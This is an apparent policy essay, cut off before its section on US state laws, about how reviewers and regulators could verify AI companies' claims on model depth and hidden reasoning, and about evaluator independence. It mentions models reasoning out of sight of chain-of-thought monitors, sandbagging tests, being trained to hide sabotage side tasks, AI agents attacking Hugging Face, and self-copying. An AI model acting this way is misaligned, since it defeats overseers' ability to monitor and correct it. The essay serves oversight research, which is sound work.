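A lie becomes harder to hide as more people know about it. Suppose 40 employees know that a claim is false, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that the reviewer hears from at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. If only five employees know, the chance falls to 23%. If 40 know but fear of dismissal reduces each person's chance of reporting to 1%, it is 33%.

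The method therefore works best in a company where many people know the design and feel safe talking to the reviewer. Those conditions are hard to meet because companies protect architectures by limiting who knows them, and an engineer who works on one component may not know the depth of the whole model. thezvi notes that OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may also have made staff less willing to talk.

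### A published depth figure

A company could calculate the depth of its own models and publish the results as multiples of an open model's depth. Redwood Research would ideally like the company to report the greatest depth among near-frontier models in more than trivial use, and the depth of the models its staff use most. The company would publish its method, with redactions if necessary, and also apply it to open models. If it found a way to rewrite its own model's computation as a shallower circuit, it would have to do the same for the open model.

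Readers could repeat the calculation for the open model, but they would have to trust the company's figure for its own model. Interviews or an inspection could provide some support for that figure. A rival would learn fairly little from the figure, because many designs have the same depth, and that depth could come from loops or extra layers.

Depth would also barely rise if agents shared parts of their key-value caches, which store what a model's attention layers computed for earlier tokens. Redwood therefore wants companies to say separately whether their agents exchange internal states or store them in shared memories.

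Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a limit on depth achieves much unless it is very low. He reported that the experts in circuit complexity he had asked agreed so far. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* contrasts his view with an earlier proposal by Fabien Roger, who would say that a model relies mainly on text if no more than 100,000 consecutive operations bypass it. By Roger's count, one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so the model could loop 250 times and stay within the limit. If Irving is right, a company could publish an accurate depth and still have a model that does worrying amounts of reasoning between tokens.

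### Tests without written reasoning

Reviewers could instead measure what a model can do when it has to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. METR used tests like this in the spring to check companies' answers about their designs. Redwood Research would compare the results with the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one measure of overall ability.

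Suppose a company's past models gained 8 points without written reasoning for every 10 points they gained overall. A new design then adds 10 points overall but 20 without written reasoning. Even without knowing what the company changed, the reviewer has good reason to suspect that the model can now do much more of its reasoning without writing it down.

These tests need no information about the architecture, and they can detect changes in training that leave depth the same. But a larger model of ordinary design would also score higher, so the score can't show which design a company used. The model might also do badly on purpose, so Redwood recommends fine-tuning it on similar tasks before measuring. The reviewer still has to trust that the company supplied the right model at its highest depth setting.

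*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* gives some idea of how much depth matters. It cites research on how long a task models can complete without written reasoning, measured by the time the task takes a person. Increasing the number of layers by a factor of 1.3 roughly doubled that length. If the pattern held, doubling the layers would multiply it by about six:

2^(log 2 / log 1.3) = 2^2.64 ≈ 6.2

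The researchers were not very confident in the factor of 1.3, and the post's author expects extra loops to help less than extra layers. The effect may be much smaller for a more worrying skill. Joey Yudelson estimated that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in SHADE-Arena, a set of tests for covert sabotage. "Twice as deep" could therefore be a large or small change, depending on what the overseer is worried about.

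Redwood also proposes testing the safeguard, a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought. Reviewers would ask the model to do an ordinary job while secretly completing a malicious side task. They would first simply tell it not to get caught, then look for prompts that better help it evade the monitor, and finally train it to hide what it was doing. If it learned to escape detection after a little training, the company should not rely on that monitor, even if the model's depth is low.

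### Inspection on company premises

A company could let a reviewer read the code in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection, and leave with only an agreed answer. Courts sometimes use a similar arrangement in software disputes, letting one side's expert read the other's source code under strict confidentiality.

The reviewer needs the code that defines the model, the settings it runs with, and a way to confirm that both are genuine. They could load the model's weights into the code they have read, enter their own text, and compare the resulting probabilities with those from the model in use. If the company had removed a loop from the code it showed them, the two sets of probabilities would normally differ.

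An inspection can establish one model's depth more firmly than interviews can, but the reviewer learns the design. The company could admit only one or two reviewers, who agree not to work for a rival for a few years, but so few people reading a large and unfamiliar codebase are more likely to overlook something. They also have to trust that the company has shown them every relevant model. Some companies may refuse even this limited access, as Anthropic does by withholding architecture from METR by default.

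### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Secure hardware could let a program inspect the architecture in place of a person. Some processors, including recent AI chips from Nvidia, have a protected mode designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering a program while it runs. The chip also signs a record of which program it loaded. A company could give such a chip its architecture file and a reviewer-approved program that calculates the architecture's depth. The chip would release only the depth and a signature.

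The calculation would take seconds and cost almost nothing, but it would prove only the depth of the model in that file. To show that the company's real models use the same design, the chips that run them would also have to produce signed records, and a frontier model runs on many chips at once. The protected mode slows large models only slightly, but setting up and checking the whole system is more expensive. The reviewer must also trust the chip's manufacturer. AI companies usually have physical access to the chips they use, and researchers with such access have repeatedly broken the protections of secure processors.

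A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The company publishes a commitment, a short string that ties the company to a particular file without revealing the contents. It then proves that a calculation on that file gave a certain result, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the file.

Proving that a large model ran correctly still takes far longer than running it. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang introduced zkLLM, which could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. The run itself would normally take about a second or less. Later systems may be faster, but the largest open models have more than a trillion parameters, and an agent may write millions of tokens during one task.

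Proofs like these usually hide the weights but require the person checking them to know the architecture, which the company wants to hide here. Proving only that a committed architecture file has a certain depth would take much less computation, because nobody would have to run the model. But the company would still have to show that its model uses the architecture in that file.

### Testing one claim

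Suppose a company claims that none of its near-frontier models is more than twice as deep as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. By Redwood Research's count, that model has a depth of about 12,200, so the limit would be about 24,400. Without the trivial balancing routines that inflate this count, the depth would be about 9,150 and the limit about 18,300. A model with a depth of 22,000 would meet the first limit but not the second.

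The company could also have chosen a deeper open model for comparison. Redwood found no open model with a chain of thought that had a depth above 17,000, so a company that picked one near that depth could allow itself a depth of almost 34,000. The reviewer should therefore agree on the reference model and the method before seeing any results.

Now suppose the company's main model has a depth of 16,000, but a team of eight is experimenting with a prototype that takes 1,000 reasoning steps in internal states and has a depth in the millions.

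| Method | What it could establish | How the prototype could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The company stands behind the claim | The person signing does not know about it, or does not count it as near-frontier |
| Interviews and a reporting channel | Staff who know the models agree with the claim | Only the eight know, and none of them speaks up |
| Published depth figure | The greatest depth among the models the company counted | The company leaves it out because few people use it |
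| Tests without written reasoning | The tested models have no unusual hidden ability | The company does not submit it |
| Inspection | The inspected models are within the limit | Its code is in a part of the system the reviewer did not see |
| Secure hardware or proofs | The recorded files or runs are within the limit | It runs on chips outside the scheme |

The prototype could be left out of the company's report without anyone lying. Redwood Research's proposal covers prototypes, but a footnote says the published maximum should ideally cover models that see "non-trivial usage", and eight people running experiments might not count. The company may also not have tested the prototype enough to know whether it qualifies as near-frontier, or may have finished its six-monthly report just before training it. Redwood partly addresses the timing problem by suggesting an extra review when a new method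 produces a near-frontier model with much greater depth, but someone still has to notice when this happens.

A better claim would cover every general-purpose model the company trained with more than a stated amount of computing power, regardless of how many people use it. Records of chip use would help a reviewer check that the company had left none out. A small prototype might still fall below the threshold, but it would be less capable and probably less dangerous.

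The reporting channel is the only method in the table that could alert a reviewer to a model they didn't know to ask about. If each of the eight team members had a 5% chance of reporting the prototype, the chance of at least one report would be about one in three.

### What OpenAI's perplexity figures show

OpenAI published another internal measurement on 22 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). This one reveals much less about its models' reasoning. AI companies typically treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

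The figures are log-perplexities, which measure how well a model predicts text it did not see in training:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token)

N is the number of tokens in the test, and p(token) is the probability the model gave each correct token after reading the ones before it. A lower score means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki says the test text came from the company's internal codebase. The scores track progress in pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict a huge body of data, before developers train it further for particular uses.

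GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, and the later model about 47%.

These scores do not show how deep a model is or how much of its reasoning people can read. Two models could score the same even if only one looped its layers. Pachocki himself says chain-of-thought reasoning does not improve perplexity, although it makes models drastically more capable. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart and OpenAI developed its reasoning models in between.

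The scores are loosely connected to hidden reasoning, because the model makes each prediction without first writing notes. A model that could do more reasoning in a single pass might predict code better, but so might a larger model or one trained on better data, and the scores don't show which of these caused an improvement.

The scores may not be comparable even among OpenAI's own models. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that it may not have corrected for this. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admitted having little held-out data.

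The release did lead to a comparison between companies. Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same data and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores were directly comparable because Microsoft also used OpenAI's method of dividing text into tokens. Neither company had to publish its architecture, but Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test data that most rivals would not get.

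Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity could show that a company had reached such a limit, but not that its monitoring was good enough to go further. He acknowledged that publishing the scores would tell competitors more about OpenAI's position, but decided that shared safety measures were more urgent. The same reasoning could support publishing a depth figure. Pachocki has already given one for Astra relative to GPT-4. If he restated it relative to an open model, outsiders could convert it into a number.

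## Whether reviewers chosen by the company can be independent

The value of an inspection depends on who carries it out, and so far the AI company under review has helped to choose that person. METR's conflict-of-interest policy, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), contains a sensible test of whether a tie like this matters. METR's staff write down every detail of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

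A company can influence its reviewer's motives through payment, future work or a job. It can also limit the reviewer's evidence by controlling scope, access, staff and the final text. Good character helps a reviewer resist these incentives, but even an honest reviewer can't report evidence the company withheld.

### Choosing the reviewer

A company can get an overly favorable review from honest people by choosing lenient reviewers. Suppose ten competent reviewers would each score a company's safeguards out of 100, and their scores follow a bell curve around the correct one, with a standard deviation of 10. If the company correctly guesses who is most lenient and hires that person, the score will be about 15 points too high on average. If it hires the four most lenient, their average score will still be about 9 points too high. If reviewers were chosen at random, their scores would be correct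 on average.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI or Anthropic chose reviewers this way. thezvi calls OpenAI's four assessors good picks, and Apollo has since criticised OpenAI in public. But readers of a favourable report can't rule out this kind of selection, which could happen without cynicism if a company just prefers people it has found easy to work with.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation groups, published an open letter in September that more than 200 researchers have signed. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. This would help more if someone other than the company picked at least one of the organisations, and if they all worked on similar terms. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI has set different terms for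 each assessor, with very different amounts of time and access.

Companies need some say over who reviews them, since a reviewer could be careless with secrets or own shares in a rival. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company with that power could reject a person for a stated reason and leave the reviewing organisation to choose the replacement.

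### Paying the reviewer

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic pays for the work. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic may be a bigger problem than the fee. NPR reports that Accenture has an agreement with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and that neither company's press release addressed the conflict. A reviewer with that much to lose might soften a finding or look less hard for one. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions rule out other significant business with the company under review, as well as any payment that depends on the findings. According to Clubic, Anthropic says it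 wants evaluators that own no shares in it and don't depend on it financially or operationally. It's hard to see how Accenture fully meets that standard while it helps to sell Anthropic's products.

A ban on all payment would limit the work to groups with generous donors. Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, as they would get in more established industries.

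METR relies on donors and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, people who work at frontier AI companies. It took no payment for the Hugging Face inquiry but used free OpenAI credits. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that free computing and its work with non-public models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Even if donors paid for the computing, METR would still need the companies to give it access to unreleased models.

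Until this autumn, a lack of money seriously constrained independent evaluators across the field. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) says they occupied a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry only two months earlier. METR has since reported roughly $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. The figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. Still, METR can clearly afford to turn down a company's money, though smaller groups may not be able to.

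### Setting the scope and controlling access

A company can get an accurate but misleading report by narrowing the scope of the review, because readers may not notice that a respected group examined only one training run. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's usual practice as open-ended testing, in which outside teams apply their own methods to a particular capability. Letting teams choose their methods is valuable, but it doesn't help a team whose main concern is outside the agreement.

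Apollo's pilot at OpenAI has already run into this difficulty. The pilot was meant to cover much more than training, but in December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale, the safety research group, said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

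Too little time can restrict a review as much as too little access to information. Under AEF-1, the Forum's standard for reporting evaluation conditions, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio had four business days with Astra. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

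A company that controls which employees a reviewer meets can keep critics away from the reviewer. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors really seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She values those conversations because employees point out what reviewers are missing. On 14 October METR proposed that developers let reviewers interview staff privately. The reviewer could choose whom to interview and include many employees with nothing unusual to say, so that managers couldn't tell who had raised a problem.

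Reviewers can publish a list of what they asked for and what the company refused, and OpenAI has accepted this for Apollo and Transluce. But the list won't mention architecture if the original agreement leaves it out and the reviewer never asks for it. Each report should therefore name the important subjects it didn't cover, whether or not the reviewer asked about them.

### Approving the text

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic's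 talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, according to one person.

Anthropic told Reuters that describing it as seeking significant control over publications "did not accurately characterize" all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

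Neither reply flatly contradicts the report. Anthropic denied that the description fitted all its discussions, so it may have fitted some, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text. But the report's account rests on anonymous sources, who may have had a stake in the talks.

The terms that Anthropic announced for METR on 15 October allow narrow redactions but give Anthropic no veto over METR's findings, according to Reuters.

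A company with no right to edit a reviewer's report can still control it through a confidentiality clause. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly use such terms with the firms they work with. But almost everything an embedded reviewer learns is confidential, so the clause can cover nearly all the evidence. The reviewer could then state a conclusion but, without the company's consent, could not publish the evidence needed to persuade anyone of it.

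The AI Evaluator Forum would limit redaction to a fixed period and a short list of reasons, such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety. But intellectual property is a broad category that includes architecture. A workable clause could protect the details of a design while guaranteeing reviewers the right to publish certain facts about it, such as whether the model is deeper than the previous one and by roughly how much.

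#### Observers and exclusive reviewers

One of Reuters' sources said the parties were also discussing two measures against leaks. Company employees would observe the embedded teams as they worked, and evaluators embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time.

A company observer might deter a reviewer from copying a design, but would also learn which files interested the reviewer and which employees came to talk. An employee with a complaint would probably not raise it in front of a colleague who reports to management. The company could limit observers to the room where reviewers read design documents, and rely elsewhere on electronic records of which files the reviewers opened.

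The effect of exclusivity depends on whether it binds individuals or organisations. If METR as a whole could work inside only one company, it would depend on that company for its embedded work and could no longer compare what it saw there with a rival's practices. If exclusivity bound only the individuals who had seen a design, METR would lose much less.

METR already separates its staff in a similar way. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This protects the company, but it also means fewer colleagues can spot the team's mistakes.

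### The prospect of more work

Even after a contract is signed, the reviewer still wants the next one, and the company decides whether to offer it. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review. Anthropic may have good reasons to start cautiously with a new partner, but this also means that SecureBio is assessing a company that is deciding whether to expand its role.

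Transluce has a similar reason for caution, because a harsh report on its OpenAI pilot could put the planned second assessment at risk. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. METR takes no fee, but it admitted that it worried about deterring future invitations, and this worry affected some of its judgment calls in the Hugging Face report. This suggests that Chowdhury is right even about reviewers that aren't paid.

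A company could reduce this pressure by agreeing to several reviews in advance and giving up the right to cancel them because of the findings. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants reviewers to have protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

Reviewers' careers can also compromise their independence. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that assessors may later join the companies they reviewed. Assessors who used to work at an AI company may still own its shares, because employees usually can't sell them for some time. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. These are useful, but a long ban on changing employers would shrink a field that already has few qualified people. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard,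 told NPR that anyone with the right expertise has probably crossed paths with the people they assess.

A company can also offer to buy the reviewer. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but a reviewer whose client might buy it has a strong reason to stay on good terms, and a cool-off period for individual staff wouldn't remove that reason.

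### What happened when pollution auditors stopped working for the polluters

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested several of these remedies together in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report the readings to the state's regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

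The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers made several changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement didn't come simply from giving the work to more honest people.

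The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters made the largest reductions.

This is strong evidence that choosing and paying one's own auditor can corrupt an audit. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. The easiest change for an AI company to accept would be moving its reviewer's fee to a neutral account, but if it still chose the reviewer and allowed no re-checks, it would be adopting only part of the package.

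The re-checks worked because a second engineer could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the numbers. Many questions about AI can't be checked this way. If two reviewers disagree about whether a model would try to escape human control, a third opinion doesn't show which of them was dishonest or careless. Facts about architecture are much easier to check, because two engineers who calculate a model's opaque serial depth from the same code, by the same method, should get the same number. If someone else occasionally repeated the calculation, they would expose a false result. The lesson from Gujarat therefore applies better to architecture than to most AI safety questions.

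Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. An engineer who re-checks a chimney learns little that a competitor would pay for, but each new person who re-checks an architecture learns the design. Gujarat's auditors were also largely interchangeable, while AI evaluators specialise. Sending biologists to assess hidden reasoning would be useless even if the draw were fair, so reviewers would have to be drawn at random from those qualified for each task.

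The fall in emissions probably also depended on the regulator's power to punish plants in Gujarat, even by closing them, which gave plants a reason to worry about an honest reading. AI reviewers don't have this power behind them. An AI company that receives a bad report from a private reviewer faces embarrassment, which may be enough to change its conduct, but the Gujarat trial provides no evidence that it is.

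### Whether reputation and donations are enough

Supporters of the present arrangements can point out that the leading reviewers behave differently from Gujarat's auditors. They don't depend on fees from the companies they assess, and they would lose most of their influence if people stopped believing them. They have also embarrassed the companies they review. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack caused OpenAI a great deal of trouble, and Apollo complained about its access while its pilot was still running.

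Donations help reviewers stay independent. METR's *Why donate?* says independent funding lets METR pursue the research it thinks most promising, and a group that can pay its staff without a company's help can reject bad terms. But donations address only one way a company can influence a review. OpenAI can narrow the scope of a donor-funded review, redact its evidence or decline to repeat it, just as it could with one it pays for.

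Bak-Coleman doubts that the donors themselves are independent. He has mapped the ties between AI companies, evaluators and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on catastrophic risk from AI. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that the charities fund evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight and previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity with similar ties paid for "Cleaner Futures" to inspect them.

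Bak-Coleman's map shows connections, but it doesn't show that any finding was wrong, and the bias could run in either direction. A donor with shares in an AI company might prefer a reassuring report, while one who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe might prefer an alarming one, and many of these charities exist because of that fear. But his main concern is whether the public can reasonably trust the reviewers, and that argument is harder to answer. Even if METR were entirely fair, someone who read the full list of ties could conclude that it fails its own test.

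Concern for their reputation keeps reviewers careful only if other people eventually find out about their mistakes. Diners soon notice when a restaurant critic praises bad food, but an evaluator's failure to spot a dangerous tendency in a model may never come to light. The model may never act on the tendency, or the company may have redacted the evidence that would have let another scientist object. Reputation is therefore a weaker safeguard for reviews of unreleased models and secret designs, where outsiders have the least chance of checking the result.

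### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier AI companies pay into one fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They were inspired by Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed a man, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. TÜV organisations now certify products ranging from cars to medical devices.

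Under the proposal, each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie use a range of $19 billion to $100 billion for that spending, which puts the contribution at $9.5 million to $50 million. They say this is comparable to what large American companies pay for financial audits. A single company at the upper end would contribute about 70% of what donors committed to METR in six months.

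The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the companies together and provide the initial funding. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The non-profit would set minimum qualifications for assessors, approve evaluation methods, and rotate assessors who had spent a set period with one company. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

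This would deal with payment and selection together, as the Gujarat trial did. It would also make reviewers' future work depend on the fund's opinion of them instead of the company's. And it could give reviewers more bargaining power, although Koivula and Tlaie don't emphasise this. At present each group of reviewers bargains alone with a much richer company. A fund that supplied reviewers to every company could insist on a standard contract covering access, staff interviews and redaction, so that no company could get an easier review by looking for reviewers who would accept weaker terms.

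One weakness of the proposal is that companies that supply most of the money may expect to influence who runs the fund. Another is that they would report how much of their capital spending counts as general-purpose AI, so they could understate it to lower their bills. Rotating reviewers keeps them from becoming too close to one company, but it exposes secrets to more people and loses the knowledge a team has built up. For architecture, a reasonable compromise might be to keep the same small group of engineers for a few years and have the fund appoint one new person for each re-check.

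Such a fund would also be voluntary unless a government required it. A company that disliked its assigned reviewer, or didn't want anyone to see its next design, could stop contributing and refuse to let the reviewer in. The fund could announce the refusal but not overrule it.

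## What governments can compel companies to disclose

A company can withdraw from a voluntary fund or a reviewer's contract, but it must obey the law of any country where it does business. A government can set a deadline for an answer, punish a false one, and order a company to change what it is doing. Whether the government learns anything about a model's architecture depends on what its laws require companies to disclose. The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires information about architecture, while the main American laws don't mention it.

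*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for using these powers. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without anyone expecting or noticing them, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after a release, and that copies of a model can spread quickly. They thought companies' own rules were a useful start, but governments would also have to help set safety standards, require companies to register and report, and punish those that fell short. They also considered requiring a licence to release a powerful model or even to train one.

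Much of this was a forecast in 2023. Since then, AI agents have attacked Hugging Face and done serious harm that their developer neither intended nor stopped in time. The attack supports a duty to report more clearly than it supports licensing. A regulator who asks a needless question wastes a company's time, but one who decides on licences without understanding the models could block a useful product or approve a dangerous one. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that governments could stifle innovation or move too slowly.

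### What the EU's AI Act says about architecture

The EU AI Act's rules on "general-purpose" AI models cover models that can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) quotes the act's rough guide for identifying them, which is at least a billion parameters and training on a large amount of data. The act places heavier duties on models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

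*Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires a company to write technical documentation for each model and keep it up to date. The company must give it to the European Commission's AI Office or to national authorities when they ask. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture, its number of parameters, and the key design choices with the reasons for them.

Businesses that build products on a model should also receive a description of it. The European Commission's *Annex 12* includes architecture and the number of parameters in that description too, but Article 53 lets companies protect their trade secrets when they inform these businesses. Article 53 makes no such exception for the AI Office, so a company can't withhold documentation from the office because it contains a trade secret. Officials must keep what they receive confidential. The 2026 agreements don't give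 private reviewers a right to documentation that contains trade secrets.

It's less clear how much the documentation would reveal. A company could write "a transformer with some repeated layers" and argue that it had described the architecture. An official couldn't calculate the model's opaque serial depth from that description, because it omits the number of layers and loops. Companies must also explain key design choices, which should reveal more, but Annex XI lets the level of detail vary with the model's size and risk. And because a company has to hand over the documentation only on request, officials might never read an accurate account of a worrying design.

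### Questions and inspections

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company for its documentation and any other information needed to assess whether it is complying with the act. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn the company about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. An official could use this power to ask how many layers a model has, how often they repeat, and whether anything other than text passes from one step to the next.

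Although the act doesn't limit looping, a company whose model has systemic risk would have a weak case for calling these questions irrelevant to compliance. Article 55 requires the company to assess and reduce such risks, and the act's introduction includes loss of human control among them. If the company relies on reading its model's chain of thought to keep that risk low, officials can hardly judge its assessment without knowing how much reasoning the model can do outside it. A company with a smaller model would have a better argument.

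According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office could engage with companies only informally until its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission sent information requests in late August. Requesting information is the mildest of the three escalating powers that Lawfare describes.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model when the company's answers to its questions are insufficient, or when officials want to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and can request access to the model's source code.

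The European Commission issued detailed rules in July 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says access may include a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may extend to every level of access that the company's own employees have. Altman and Amodei promised outside reviewers something similar in September, but the EU can order this access, which can include the model's architecture.

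The regulation also addresses several weaknesses of private review. The Commission chooses the experts, and a company can give reasons for objecting but cannot veto the choice. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts the expert has had with AI companies during at least the previous 12 months. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the inspectors looked at.

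An inspector with this access could check a company's description of a model's design against the code. But the Commission must first decide to open an evaluation, and the access must suit its purpose. The act doesn't give officials a permanent presence at the company, so they may know less about its everyday work than METR's team at Anthropic does.

### What happens if a company refuses

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, and €15 million is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine companies for intentional or negligent breaches, including giving misleading answers and refusing to provide access. The company can respond before the Commission decides, and the EU's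 Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Fines may not stop a company that thinks it is about to beat its competitors. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can also request that a company reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. A company that fails to comply can be fined. In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be initial evidence that the company has broken the act, as well as a risk of serious damage.

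These powers are much stronger than a private reviewer's, but the act doesn't forbid deep or looped architectures, so a company that accurately discloses one hasn't broken a rule merely by using it. The Commission would have to show that the company had failed to deal with the resulting risk.

### Models that stay inside the company

The EU AI Act's duties generally begin when a company places a model on the EU market. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory introduction, also excludes a company's own model when the company uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

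These statements are hard to reconcile. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, was on public sale, so the act covered it if OpenAI offered it in the EU. It's less clear whether the act covered the research model that ran most of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it didn't intend to release that model, and could argue that it was a prototype and therefore outside the definition. The Commission could point to the sentence about systemic risk, but that sentence is in a recital, which only helps to interpret the act and can't override its articles, so OpenAI would probably have the better argument.

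An unreleased model that writes most of a company's code is a borderline case. The company might call this an internal process, while officials could argue that it has become essential to the products customers use. A court may eventually have to decide. Until then, the company could run thousands of internal agents on a new architecture without any clear duty to describe that architecture to the AI Office.

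The gap narrows if the company later releases the model, since the documentation must then describe how the company trained and tested it. Officials could learn about the design then, but the most dangerous period may already be over. A misaligned model can sabotage research or copy itself while only employees use it, and a thief can steal it before release.

### State laws in the United States

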